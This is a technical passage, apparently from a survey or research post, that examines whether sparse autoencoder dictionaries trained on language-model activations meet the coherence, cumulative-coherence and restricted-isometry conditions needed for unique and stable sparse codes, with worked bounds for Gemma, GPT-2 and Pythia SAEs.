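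Some atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues expect this because many concepts have two sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and a model can represent both along one axis. An SAE with non-negative coefficients can move only one way along each atom, so it needs two opposite atoms to cover the axis. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by solving for the best SAE when the data vary along one dimension. One atom is optimal if the data are sparse, but two opposite atoms are optimal if the data are dense, so successful training should produce these pairs.

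Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured the effect in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. For each atom, they found the partner with the largest product of two cosines, one between the encoder vectors and one between the decoder vectors. Most dense atoms, especially those active on more than 30 per cent of tokens, had a product above 0.9. Neither cosine can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the decoder cosine in those pairs must be above 0.9 in absolute value. Near-identical atoms would also score highly, but they saw no such pairs, so the paired atoms point in nearly opposite directions. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and at different layers.

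Opposite atoms are a smaller problem than their cosines suggest. Nelson and colleagues list them as a barrier to identifiability because the classical theorems allow negative coefficients, so one unit of d and minus one unit of −d are two codes for the same vector. An SAE with non-negative coefficients cannot produce the second code, so this ambiguity does not arise. Merging each opposite pair into a single atom with a signed coefficient also removes the pair from the calculation and leaves the reconstructions almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK design does this during training by keeping the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. The Welch bound still applies to the merged dictionary.

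Near-duplicates have no such excuse. If two atoms point in almost the same direction, an SAE can swap one for the other at little cost, and restricting the signs does not help. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) plots each atom's cosine with its nearest neighbour for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The distribution lies well above the one for random directions. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. These are a small minority, and the live ones among them are not typical atoms, but for the coherence condition one pair is enough. (Sun and colleagues' failure to find duplicates is compatible with this, since the excess appears only in some of the SAEs and their score requires the encoder vectors to match as well.)

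The condition would still fail if the outliers were deleted. In a random dictionary with 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs for this model, a typical atom has a cosine of about 0.08 with its nearest neighbour. A cosine that high limits the guarantee to k = 6, and atoms in the trained dictionaries have closer neighbours than atoms in random ones. For the guarantee to reach k = 40, every atom's cosine with its nearest neighbour would have to be below 0.0127.

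Valentin and colleagues made a similar plot for 4,096 atoms on Gemma 2 2B. For their own algorithm, which alternates between finding codes and updating atoms, the plot shows a notable spike of atoms that have a neighbour at a cosine of almost 1. The algorithm's dictionaries are most coherent when k is small, which is when the guarantee would otherwise be easiest to obtain. Training the atoms in nested groups, known as Matryoshka training, reduces the overlap both for their method and for SAEs. The plot uses signed cosines, so it misses atoms that point in opposite directions, and coherence as the theorem defines it may be even higher. Their dictionaries still perform about as well as SAEs on most of a standard set of benchmarks, so a dictionary can be useful even when it is too coherent for the guarantee to apply.

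Several papers report an average over pairs of atoms instead of the maximum, which can hide pairs that are nearly identical. Miller and colleagues note that SAEs tend to have high self-coherence, but they define and control the mean squared cosine. A dictionary made of an orthonormal basis and an exact copy of it has μ = 1, yet its mean squared cosine is 1/(2d − 1), the lowest that the Welch argument allows for 2d atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the mean absolute cosine to look for the right k. In a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, changing one pair's cosine from 0 to 0.97 raises that mean by about 10⁻⁷.

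That paper does offer a possible explanation for high coherence. In toy models with known features, the mean cosine was lowest when k matched the true number of active features. When k was too low or too high, the atoms became mixtures of several features, so they overlapped more. If this explanation is right, some of the measured coherence comes from poor training settings, and the true features may be better separated than the learned atoms.

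But some features may really be close together. Suppose a concept occupies a circle, as researchers have found for the days of the week, and an SAE places seven atoms evenly around it. Neighbouring atoms then have a cosine of 0.62 and nearly opposite ones have a cosine of −0.90, both far above 1/3 in absolute value. Adding atoms brings neighbours closer still. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also allows concepts at the same level of a hierarchy to overlap, while keeping different levels orthogonal. If language models are organised like this, the true dictionary itself violates the coherence condition, and better training would reproduce the violation.

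### Is one bad pair to blame?

Valentin and colleagues' "blunt instrument" complaint has force, but cumulative coherence, also called the Babel function, is a finer measure. For a given number r, μ₁(r) is the largest sum, over all atoms, of an atom's r largest absolute cosines with other atoms. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) apply it to SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* so that a single large cosine does not decide the result. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) also treats it as the better measure for describing how overlap affects sparse codes.

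The uniqueness proof still works if we instead bound the combined contribution of the other 2k − 1 atoms by μ₁(2k − 1)|v_j|. Codes are therefore unique whenever μ₁(2k − 1) < 1. This condition is at least as easy to satisfy as the original because μ₁(r) ≤ rμ.

Cumulative coherence gives a much better guarantee than plain coherence when a dictionary is good apart from one moderately bad pair. If that pair has a cosine of 0.5 and every other cosine is 0.0156, the Welch minimum for the large case, plain coherence guarantees only k = 1, while cumulative coherence guarantees k = 17. If the bad pair has a cosine of 0.97, however, that cosine alone nearly reaches the limit on the cumulative sum, and both measures guarantee only k = 1.

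The dense opposite pairs in trained SAEs have much the same effect. A partner with an absolute cosine above 0.9 leaves less than 0.1 for all the other atoms combined. At k = 2, the cosines of two more atoms must sum to less than that. If the rest of the dictionary were random, with 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, a typical atom's two largest cosines would add up to about 0.17. So the condition already fails at k = 2 unless one merges the opposite atoms first.

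Random dictionaries have no outliers of this kind, so their limits rise only a little, from about 3 to at most 4 in the small case and from about 5 to at most 7 in the large case. In the small case, the nine largest absolute cosines of a typical atom add up to about 1.08, which rules out k = 5. In the large case, the fifteen largest add up to about 1.06, which rules out k = 8.

Cumulative coherence helps when an untypical pair of atoms inflates the coherence, but it gives no gain for an ideal dictionary. The Welch argument shows that some atom's squared cosines with the others add up to at least m/d − 1. If this total is spread evenly over the m − 1 other atoms, each cosine equals the Welch minimum. If it is spread unevenly, the r largest cosines add up to more, provided that r² < m. So μ₁(r) is at least r times the Welch minimum, and the limits of k = 15 and k = 32 imposed by d and m still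 hold.

Costa and colleagues instead measured overlap only among atoms that are active together, using SAEs with 1,000 atoms and k = 10 trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Among standard SAEs, the ReLU version was the most coherent and TopK the least, both across the whole dictionary and among atoms active together. They also built an SAE that picks atoms one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Its dictionary was more coherent than the others, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. They report the same contrast for large vision models.

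Low overlap among the atoms in a code is a good sign, but it does not establish that the code is unique, because the uniqueness proof compares two codes and the second may use atoms that the first does not. For example, if two atoms are nearly identical, an encoder that picks atoms one at a time is unlikely to use both on the same input. Overlap measured only among active atoms could then be low even though the encoder's choice between the two is arbitrary.

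Coherence and cumulative coherence are also blunt measures because the proofs for both assume that all the overlaps have the same sign. In an ideal dictionary for the small case, 79 cosines of 0.0325 would then add up to 2.57, well over the limit of 1. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about √79 × 0.0325, or 0.29. Donoho and colleagues saw a similar gap in their synthetic experiments, where codes were typically far more stable than their bounds guaranteed. A condition that accounts for cancellation has to consider whole sets of atoms together, as the restricted isometry constant does.

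## Do restricted isometry conditions hold at these sizes?

The restricted isometry constant δ_s accounts for cancellation between atoms, so it can avoid the √d limit on sparsity that coherence imposes. For random dictionaries the gain is large. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, quote a standard result that for s random atoms in d dimensions, whatever the coefficients, the ratio of the combination's squared length to that of the coefficient vector typically lies between about (1 − √(s/d))² and (1 + √(s/d))². In the large case, with s = 2k = 100, this range is 0.71 to 1.34, a distortion of 0.34. The coherence bound on the same distortion is (s − 1)μ, or 99 × 0.11 ≈ 11, which is too large to be useful.

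That result describes one typical set of atoms, and a restricted isometry condition must hold for every set. There are roughly exp(s ln(em/s)) sets, but the chance that any one of them is much worse than typical is exponentially small in d. The number of sets therefore matters only through its logarithm, and a random dictionary satisfies the condition with high probability once

d > C · k ln(m/k)

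for some constant C. Here k appears to the first power, whereas coherence requires d to grow with k².

If C were 1, both examples would have enough dimensions. The large case would need 50 × ln(20,000) ≈ 495 and has 4,096, while the small case would need 40 × ln(102.4) ≈ 185 and has 768. The large case has enough dimensions for C up to 8.3 and the small case for C up to 4.1, so the answer depends on C.

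### Putting in the constants

A guarantee of this kind combines a theorem about how small δ must be with a proof that random dictionaries achieve it.

The best-known theorems concern ℓ1 minimisation, which Candès showed in 2008 recovers every k-sparse code exactly if δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. In *On Recovery of Sparse Signals via ℓ1 Minimization*, Cai, Xu and Zhang (2008) pointed out that this condition is stricter than another already known to be sufficient. In *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, Cai and Zhang (2013) raised the limit to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and proved that, for any larger limit and large enough k, some dictionary satisfies the condition but ℓ1 minimisation fails on some k-sparse code. An SAE's one-step encoder is a weaker method than ℓ1 minimisation, so these limits are a lenient test for SAEs.

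The simplest proof for random dictionaries takes the entries of D to be independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, which gives atoms of length close to one. For one set of s atoms, the probability that the largest singular value exceeds 1 + √(s/d) + t is at most exp(−dt²/2). Let N_s be the number of sets. Multiplying the probability by N_s covers them all, and the product falls below one when t passes √(2 ln N_s / d). Candes and Tao's bound follows, which Bah and Tanner (2010), in *Improved Bounds on Restricted Isometry Constants for Gaussian Matrices*, restate. In the notation used here, it is

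δ_s ≤ (1 + √(s/d) + √(2 ln N_s / d))² − 1.

In the large case, k = 5 means s = 10. There are 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten atoms, so ln N_s = 123.1. The two square roots are 0.049 and 0.245, and the bound is 1.294² − 1 = 0.68, just below the limit of 0.707. This margin keeps the probability of a bad draw below about 4 in a million. At k = 6 the bound is 0.74, which is above the limit.

In the small case, k = 1 gives 8.4 million pairs and a bound of 0.57, and k = 2 gives a bound of 0.83. The certified sparsity is therefore 5 in the large case and 1 in the small case, while the SAEs use 50 and 40. With Candès's limit of 0.414, the certified sparsity drops to 1 in the large case, and the small case has no guarantee.

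These numbers are no better than those from the coherence bound, which guarantees unique codes in random dictionaries up to k = 4 or 5 in the large case and k = 3 in the small one. The restricted isometry bound grows faster with d, but at 768 dimensions it is still no higher than the coherence bound.

### Squeezing out more

Part of the loss comes from the proof. Blanchard and colleagues replace the bound exp(−dt²/2) with a more accurate one based on the exact distribution of the eigenvalues. Write ρ for s/d. The probability that the squared length grows by a factor of λ or more on a given set is then roughly exp(dψ), where

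ψ = ½[(1 + ρ) ln λ + 1 + ρ − ρ ln ρ − λ].

The condition holds for every set if dψ + ln N_s is negative at λ = 1.707. In the large case, the sum is −278.5 + 255.5 = −23.0 at k = 11, so the condition holds. At k = 12 it is −272.8 + 276.8 = 4.0, so the proof fails. In the small case, the same calculation proves the condition for k = 3.

Rescaling the dictionary gives a second improvement. Multiplying the whole dictionary by a constant changes δ but not which code ℓ1 minimisation finds. Stretching is the larger of the two distortions in these examples, so shrinking the dictionary slightly balances them. The condition is then that the ratio of the greatest squared stretch to the least must be below 1.707/0.293 ≈ 5.83. In the large case the limit is k = 27, where the bounds are 2.11 and 0.367, a ratio of 5.8. At k = 28 the ratio is 5.9. In the small case the limit is k = 7.

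Cai and Zhang also prove a family of conditions, δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t) for t ≥ 4/3. With t between 3 and 4, the condition allows more distortion but must hold for larger sets of atoms. The best t raises the certified sparsity slightly further, to about 31 and 9.

Blanchard and colleagues compare restricted isometry with two other ways of proving that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code from noiseless data. They consider random dictionaries so large that only the ratios of k, d and m matter. At the most favourable ratio of atoms to dimensions, their restricted isometry analysis requires at least 317 dimensions per active atom. A geometric argument by Rudelson and Vershynin requires 56, and Donoho's analysis of high-dimensional polytopes requires 5.9. The small case has 19 dimensions per active atom and the large case has 82.

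These are minimum requirements, and wider dictionaries need more. For example, Rudelson and Vershynin's condition requires d to exceed k(12 + 8γ² ln(m/k)), where γ² is about 1.2 in both examples. With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this allows k up to about 38, even though 82 is well above 56.

| Route to a guarantee for a random dictionary | Small case (uses k = 40) | Large case (uses k = 50) |
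|---|---|---|
| Candès's limit, simple bound | none | 1 |
| Cai and Zhang's limit, simple bound | 1 | 5 |
| Cai and Zhang's limit, sharper bound | 3 | 11 |
| Sharper bound, dictionary rescaled | 7 | 27 |
| Sharper bound, rescaled, best t | 9 | 31 |
| Rudelson and Vershynin's argument | 11 | 38 |

With the sharper bound and rescaling, a million random atoms would need about 7,200 dimensions to support k = 50, less than twice what the large case has. The small case would need about 3,400 dimensions, more than four times its 768. Guaranteeing unique codes through coherence would require around 480,000 dimensions in the large case at k = 50.

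The figure of 7,200 dimensions corresponds to a constant C of about 14.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a constant of 1 and calculated 920 dimensions for 100 active concepts out of a million. With C at 14.5, a restricted isometry certificate for the same concepts would need roughly 13,000 dimensions.

### False, or only unproved?

For random dictionaries in the small case, Cai and Zhang's condition fails at k = 40, although a proof that stops at k = 7 does not by itself show this. The typical range for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions extends up to (1 + √(80/768))² ≈ 1.75, a distortion of 0.75. At this finite size the average distortion is slightly lower, but still above the condition's limit of 0.707. The condition must hold for every set of 80 atoms, and even a typical set violates it.

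Rescaling would make the condition hold for a typical set of atoms, but probably not for the worst set. Blanchard and colleagues ran local searches for sets of atoms with extreme eigenvalues, in matrices of 200 and 400 dimensions with up to 20 atoms per dimension. The proven bounds exceeded the distortions they found by a factor of at most 1.83 for stretching and 1.32 for shrinking. If those factors also hold in 768 dimensions, some combination of 80 atoms in the small case has its squared length multiplied by at least 2.56, and another by at most 0.30. The ratio between these is at least 8.5, above the limit of 5.83.

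Another version of the condition involves only sets of k atoms. Cai and Zhang cite its limit, δ_k < 1/3, as another that cannot be relaxed. In the small case, a typical set of 40 random atoms has a distortion of about 0.51. Its ratio of greatest to least squared stretch is about 2.5, but the condition requires a ratio below 2, so this version fails even after rescaling.

A random dictionary of the large size may satisfy the rescaled condition, but the available bounds cannot prove it. The same calculation for 100 atoms puts the worst ratio between 4.4 and 10.5, a range that includes the limit of 5.83. The lower figure is uncertain because the large case has 244 atoms per dimension, far more than the matrices that Blanchard and colleagues searched.

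Better bounds on δ alone are unlikely to help much. Bah and Tanner tightened the proof by grouping sets that share many atoms, since such sets have similar singular values, but this improved the bounds by only 0.5 to 1 per cent in very sparse problems. They add that the known recovery conditions typically hold only when k/d is around 0.001, whereas k/d is 0.012 in the large case and 0.052 in the small case. Blanchard and colleagues also replaced their proven constants with the distortions they had found. This raised the permitted sparsity by at most a factor of 2.5, which would still require about 127 dimensions per active atom.

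ℓ1 minimisation may still succeed on random dictionaries at these sizes, because the restricted isometry condition is sufficient but not necessary. The polytope analysis, with its minimum of 5.9 dimensions per active atom, shows how conservative the restricted isometry argument can be. That argument also ignores the signs of the coefficients. According to Blanchard and colleagues, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to recover non-negative k-sparse codes with a specially designed dictionary, which would be 81 dimensions in the small case. SAE codes are usually non-negative, but SAE dictionaries are not designed for this purpose.

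### The half that survives

Uniqueness requires a much weaker condition than recovery by ℓ1 minimisation. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it depends only on the lower bound in the isometry condition. No combination of 2k atoms may shrink to zero, but combinations can stretch by any amount.

Random dictionaries pass that test easily. Any d random atoms are linearly independent with probability one, so k-sparse codes are unique up to k = d/2. The bounds of Blanchard and colleagues also give a lower limit on σ_min. In the large case, the squared length of a combination of 100 atoms is at least about 0.25 times that of its coefficient vector, so σ_min is at least about 0.50. In the small case, the factor for combinations of 80 atoms is at least about 0.08, so σ_min is at least about 0.28.

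These are worst-case guarantees at the sparsity SAEs use, which coherence could not provide. They also give the inequality for two codes over the same dictionary a finite stability constant, though that constant may not be useful. But they apply to dictionaries whose atoms are drawn at random, which is not how training produces them.

### Trained dictionaries

For two unit atoms, δ₂ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. δₛ cannot shrink as s increases, because a code with two nonzero entries also counts as a code with at most 80. So a single pair of atoms with an absolute cosine above 0.707, which means they lie within 45 degrees of each other or of each other's opposites, violates Cai and Zhang's condition at every k. Rescaling the dictionary does not help, because such a pair also exceeds the permitted ratio.

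Requiring atoms to be at least 45 degrees apart is much looser than the coherence condition, which requires every absolute cosine to be below 0.0127 at k = 40. Some Gemma Scope SAEs still violate it, with between 10 and 100 atoms that have a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. For those dictionaries, δ_2k is at least 0.97 even at k = 1, and σ_min over any larger number of atoms is at most √0.03 ≈ 0.17. The restricted isometry condition is therefore false for them, and no improvement in the constants would change that.

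The nearly opposite pairs among dense atoms also violate the condition, but merging them fixes this, as it does for coherence. One could merge near-duplicates as well, since removing a hundred of the dictionary's 16,384 atoms would do little harm.

Larger groups of atoms can still break the condition after this cleaning. Suppose 80 atoms describe related features and have an average pairwise cosine of only 0.057. Adding them with equal weights gives a squared length 1 + 79 × 0.057 ≈ 5.5 times that of the coefficient vector. The average factor over the remaining directions is 1 − 0.057 ≈ 0.94, so at least one combination has a factor no larger than that. The ratio is then at least 5.8, which reaches the limit for the small case even after rescaling. No pair in the group needs to stand out, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions already has a standard deviation of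 0.036.

Features that lie in a plane violate the condition more severely. In the example of seven atoms placed around a circle for the days of the week, any three atoms are linearly dependent. Some nontrivial combination of them therefore has length zero, so δ₃ is at least 1 and uniqueness fails at k = 2. Even the lower half of the condition, which random dictionaries easily satisfy, fails here. If the atoms are only close to a plane, σ_min is positive but small.

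### Why nobody can certify a decoder

Even if a trained dictionary has no suspicious pairs and no obvious clusters, confirming the condition would mean examining every set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues note that the number of combinations makes this intractable. The small case has about 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 atoms, even for the version with δ_k, and the large case has about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 for the version with δ_2k. Valentin and colleagues recommend restricted isometry as a more nuanced measure than coherence, but leave its study in transformer embeddings to future work.

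Certifying the restricted isometry property is NP-hard, so an efficient alternative to enumeration that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that the problem is NP-hard by showing that an efficient test would also solve subset sum, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

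Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that deciding whether any constant δ_k below one is valid is coNP-complete. When the answer is no, a set of at most k linearly dependent atoms proves it and is quick to check. A yes answer has no short proof in general unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So even someone who knew that a decoder satisfied the condition might have no practical way to prove it to others.

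Settling for an approximate answer does not obviously help. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness result to approximate certification for every δ between 0 and 1. However, its proof covers only approximations that are very close to exact, and the paper leaves open whether a much coarser certificate is also hard to compute. According to the paper, the most important open problem is the average-case difficulty of certifying matrices drawn from a natural distribution, across the range of sizes that people use.

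Worst-case hardness also does not rule out that a particular SAE decoder is easy to certify, but existing algorithms are unlikely to help. Bah and Tanner report that methods for computing accurate bounds on δ for a given matrix have had limited success and are effective only when k is of the order of √d. Coherence guarantees have the same scaling, so these methods cannot verify for a real dictionary the advantage that restricted isometry has in theory for random ones.

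Refuting the condition is much easier than proving it. If a dictionary contains near-duplicates, a table of pairwise cosines is enough. For a dictionary without near-duplicates, one could run the local searches that Blanchard and colleagues used on matrices of up to 8,000 columns, about twice the width of the small case. Finding a set of columns that violates the condition would refute it, but finding none would not prove it. Nelson and colleagues avoid this problem by using an approximate version of the condition that covers only the unions of two supports that occur in the data.

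## If the conditions held, how large would the error bounds be?

If an SAE's dictionary satisfied one of these conditions, the corresponding theorem would bound the difference between two codes by a stability constant times the reconstruction error. That bound could still be too large to be useful.

In most of the theorems, the constant multiplies the sum of two terms, the noise separating x from the true code's reconstruction and the residual that the estimated code leaves. For two SAE codes, both terms are ε‖x‖, so the constant that multiplies ε is twice the one stated in the theorem. The tables below include this doubling.

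### How much error can a bound absorb?

If the stability constant is C, the bound on the relative error of a code is Cε. It beats the guess that every coefficient is zero only if ε is below 1/C, which means that FVU is below 1/C². For the general inequality, C is 2/σ_min, so the rule is

FVU < σ_min²/4.

Atoms have length one, so σ_min is at most 1. So at an FVU of 0.25 or more, no dictionary gives a useful bound, even if its atoms are all orthogonal.

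The rule treats the input and the code as equally long, but the FVU ceiling of 0.25 holds without that simplification if each residual is at right angles to its reconstruction, as it is when the coefficients minimise the error. Both reconstructions then have the same length and make the same angle with x, and the sine of that angle is ε. The reconstructions are therefore at most 2ε‖Dz‖ apart, so the codes differ by at most 2ε‖Dz‖/σ_min. Since ‖Dz‖ is at least σ_min‖z‖, this bound is at least 2ε‖z‖. At an FVU of 0.25, ε is 0.5, so the bound is at least the full length of the code.

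These bounds are easier to interpret as counts of differing features. If two codes of length one each have k equal coefficients and differ in r of their active features, the squared distance between them is 2r/k. A bound of B therefore allows up to kB²/2 features to differ, which is half of them at B = 1 and all of them at B = 1.41.

To guarantee that the same features are active in both codes, B must be below √(2/k). Even with orthogonal atoms, that requires an FVU below 1/(2k), or 1 per cent when k = 50. Donoho and colleagues prove a similar result for a greedy algorithm that picks atoms one at a time. The algorithm finds the right support if every nonzero coefficient exceeds twice the noise level divided by 1 − μ(2k − 1). For 50 equal coefficients and orthogonal atoms, this requires an FVU below 0.5 per cent.

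### Constants from coherence

Donoho and colleagues derive the constant 1/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)) for the sparsest code that reconstructs x to within the allowed error. In the large case, the lowest possible coherence is almost exactly 1/64, which makes the constant 1.4 at k = 16 and 8 at k = 32. At k = 33 the number under the root is negative, so the theorem no longer applies.

For ℓ1 minimisation, their constant has 4k − 1 in place of 2k − 1, so it reaches the same value at half the sparsity k. Cai and colleagues replaced it with a constant that allows k to be about 47 per cent larger. The next table shows all three constants doubled, with μ = 1/64. Its last column applies the FVU rule to the constant for the sparsest code.

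| k | Sparsest code | ℓ1 (Donoho and colleagues) | ℓ1 (Cai and colleagues) | Largest useful FVU, sparsest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 16 | 11.5 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 3.2 | none | 25 | 0.098 |
| 24 | 3.9 | none | none | 0.066 |
| 28 | 5.3 | none | none | 0.035 |
| 32 | 16 | none | none | 0.004 |
| 33 | none | none | none | none |

The constant for the sparsest code starts near 2 and doubles only after k passes 24, three-quarters of the way to the limit. Most of the growth comes in the last few values of k before the limit. The newer ℓ1 constant is smaller than the older one only near the old limit, and at k = 8 it is nearly twice as large.

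Some of this divergence comes from the proofs. Tseng (2009), in *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations*, derived an ℓ1 bound that stays finite where the 2006 constant becomes infinite and covers nearly twice the sparsity. So the jump to 16 at k = 16 does not mean that ℓ1 minimisation becomes unstable there.

When coherence is close to 1, however, sparse codes can actually be unstable. Tseng gives an example with orthogonal atoms plus one more that points almost exactly opposite to one of them. The sparsest code uses two atoms, with huge coefficients that nearly cancel, while ℓ1 minimisation spreads the same vector over all the orthogonal atoms. As the two atoms become closer to exact opposites, the codes move arbitrarily far apart, although both reconstruct the vector perfectly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)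 describes the same weakness in SAEs, where the ℓ1 solution becomes unstable and harder for a shallow encoder to approximate as atoms become more correlated.

### Constants from restricted isometry

The best-known constant comes from Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*. With δ standing for δ_2k, ℓ1 minimisation recovers the code to within

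4√(1 + δ) / (1 − (1 + √2)δ)

times the noise level. This formula already allows for both error terms. Cai and Zhang later obtained √(2(1 + δ)) / (1 − √2·δ), which multiplies the sum of the two terms and therefore needs doubling. The last column of the table gives the constant for any two k-sparse codes, 2/√(1 − δ), which follows from the general inequality.

| δ_2k | Candès | Cai and Zhang | Any two k-sparse codes |
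|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 138 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | none | 24 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | none | 367 | 3.7 |

At δ = 0.4, better proofs reduced the constant from 138 to 7.7, mainly by raising the value of δ at which it becomes infinite, from 0.414 to 0.707. But even at δ = 0, Cai and Zhang's constant is 2√2, so the bound is useful only if FVU is below 0.125. FVU must be below 0.054 at δ = 0.2 and below 0.017 at δ = 0.4.

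These two constants apply to codes produced by ℓ1 minimisation, which may have more than k nonzero entries. If both codes are known to be k-sparse, as TopK codes are, the constant in the last column applies, and it stays below 4 throughout the table. A typical set of 100 random atoms in the large case has a distortion of 0.34. If no set had a higher distortion, Cai and Zhang's constant would be 6.3 and the one in the last column would be 2.5.

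### Constants up to half the spark

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten proved the general inequality for every k below half the spark. It is at least as tight as the coherence bound wherever both apply. For μ = 1/64 and k = 32, coherence guarantees only that σ_min is at least 0.125, while a typical set of 64 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions has a σ_min of 0.875.

The constant 2/σ_min never shrinks as k grows, because adding an atom to a set of fewer than d atoms never raises the smallest singular value. Babaie-Zadeh, Jutten and Mohimani (2011), in *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems*, quote the standard result that σ_min for a fixed set of 2k random atoms is close to 1 − √(2k/d) when d is large.

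| 2k/d | Typical σ_min | Stability constant 2/σ_min | Largest useful FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.024 (large case) | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.104 (small case) | 0.68 | 3.0 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 6.8 | 0.021 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9 | 0.051 | 39 | 0.0007 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 399 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 0 in the limit | unbounded | none |

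A random dictionary has unique codes up to k = d/2, so Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's theorem applies to almost every row, but in the last few rows the constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Both SAE examples are near the top of the table, where the constant is between 2 and 3.

All these figures assume that both codes have at most k nonzero entries. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed k, so one might treat their k largest coefficients as the code and the rest as small leftovers. The bound from Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues allows for such leftovers, but if they are as large as α, it gains a term of (1/σ_min + 1)·mα. In the large case, with a typical σ_min, this term is about 2.2 million times α.

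This is too pessimistic for SAEs, because most coefficients are exactly zero. The same proof works if m is replaced by the number of nonzero entries in the two codes combined. With 120 nonzero entries, the factor falls to 262, so the leftovers alone make the bound vacuous if they reach 0.4 per cent of the code's length. An average coefficient at k = 50 is about 14 per cent of that length, so leaving out even one of that size would make the bound vacuous. Setting k to the largest number of active atoms is therefore usually better, even though it makes σ_min smaller.

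### The worst set is much worse than a typical one

A worst-case guarantee has to use the smallest σ_min among all sets of 2k atoms. Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues quote a bound for one random set, due to Davidson and Szarek. The probability that the set's σ_min is below 1 − √(2k/d) − r is at most exp(−dr²/2). In the small case, with r = 0.1, this probability is at most about 2 per cent for a given set of 80 atoms.

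There are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets, however, so some will fall short by much more. To cover all N of them, as in the restricted isometry proof, r must reach √(2 ln N / d). In the small case that is √(2 × 391/768) ≈ 1.01, which exceeds the typical σ_min of 0.68, so the argument gives no positive lower bound. It stops giving one at about k = 20. In the large case r is 0.70, which reduces the typical σ_min of 0.84 to a guaranteed 0.14.

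The sharper estimates behind the restricted isometry results raise the guaranteed σ_min to about 0.28 in the small case and 0.50 in the large one, though the true minimum is probably higher. If the gap that Blanchard and colleagues found between proven bounds and search results also holds at these sizes, the worst set has a σ_min of no more than about 0.55 in the small case and 0.66 in the large one. A worst-case guarantee for a random dictionary would then require an FVU below a threshold that lies between 0.02 and 0.075 in the small case, and between 0.06 and 0.11 in the large one.

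A trained dictionary can have a much smaller σ_min than this. The near-duplicate atoms in some Gemma Scope SAEs limit it to at most 0.17. The stability constant is then at least 11.5, and the bound is vacuous unless FVU is below 0.75 per cent.

### Multiplying by the observed error

The small case has an FVU of 0.166, so ε is 0.407. For a typical random set of 80 atoms, σ_min is 0.677 and the bound is 2 × 0.407/0.677 ≈ 1.20, which is larger than the error from guessing zero. This bound excludes complete disagreement between two codes of equal length, but if their coefficients are also equal, it allows 28 of the 40 active features to differ. For the sets that contain the worst case, the bound is between 1.5 and 2.9, which is too large to exclude even complete disagreement.

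In the large case, an FVU of 0.33 gives a bound of 1.36 for a typical set and between 1.7 and 2.3 for the worst set.

Other published SAEs have lower errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.157 for an SAE on GPT-2 with about 57 active atoms per token. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that its TopK SAEs, trained on Pythia-160M, explain about 90, 93 and 95 per cent of the variance at k = 32, 64 and 128. The table shows the results of the typical-set formula for each SAE, assuming GPT-2 is the small version with 768 dimensions.

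| SAE | k | FVU | Typical σ_min | Largest useful FVU | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small case (Nelson and colleagues) | 40 | 0.166 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 1.20 |
| Same, with multistep encoder | 40 | 0.148 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 1.14 |
| GPT-2 (*Massive Activations*) | 57 | 0.157 | 0.62 | 0.095 | 1.29 |
| Pythia-160M (*Beyond SAEs*) | 32 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.126 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M (*Beyond SAEs*) | 64 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.088 | 0.89 |
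| Pythia-160M (*Beyond SAEs*) | 128 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.045 | 1.06 |
| Large case | 50 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.178 | 1.36 |

Two of the SAEs from *Beyond SAEs* narrowly pass the test. At k = 32, a bound of 0.89 allows 12 of the 32 features to differ, and it applies only if the relevant 64 atoms are as well separated as random ones. It is also unclear why these SAEs reconstruct the same language model's activations so much better than the small case. Part of the gap may come from pooling, since Nelson and colleagues scale every activation to length one and the others may not.

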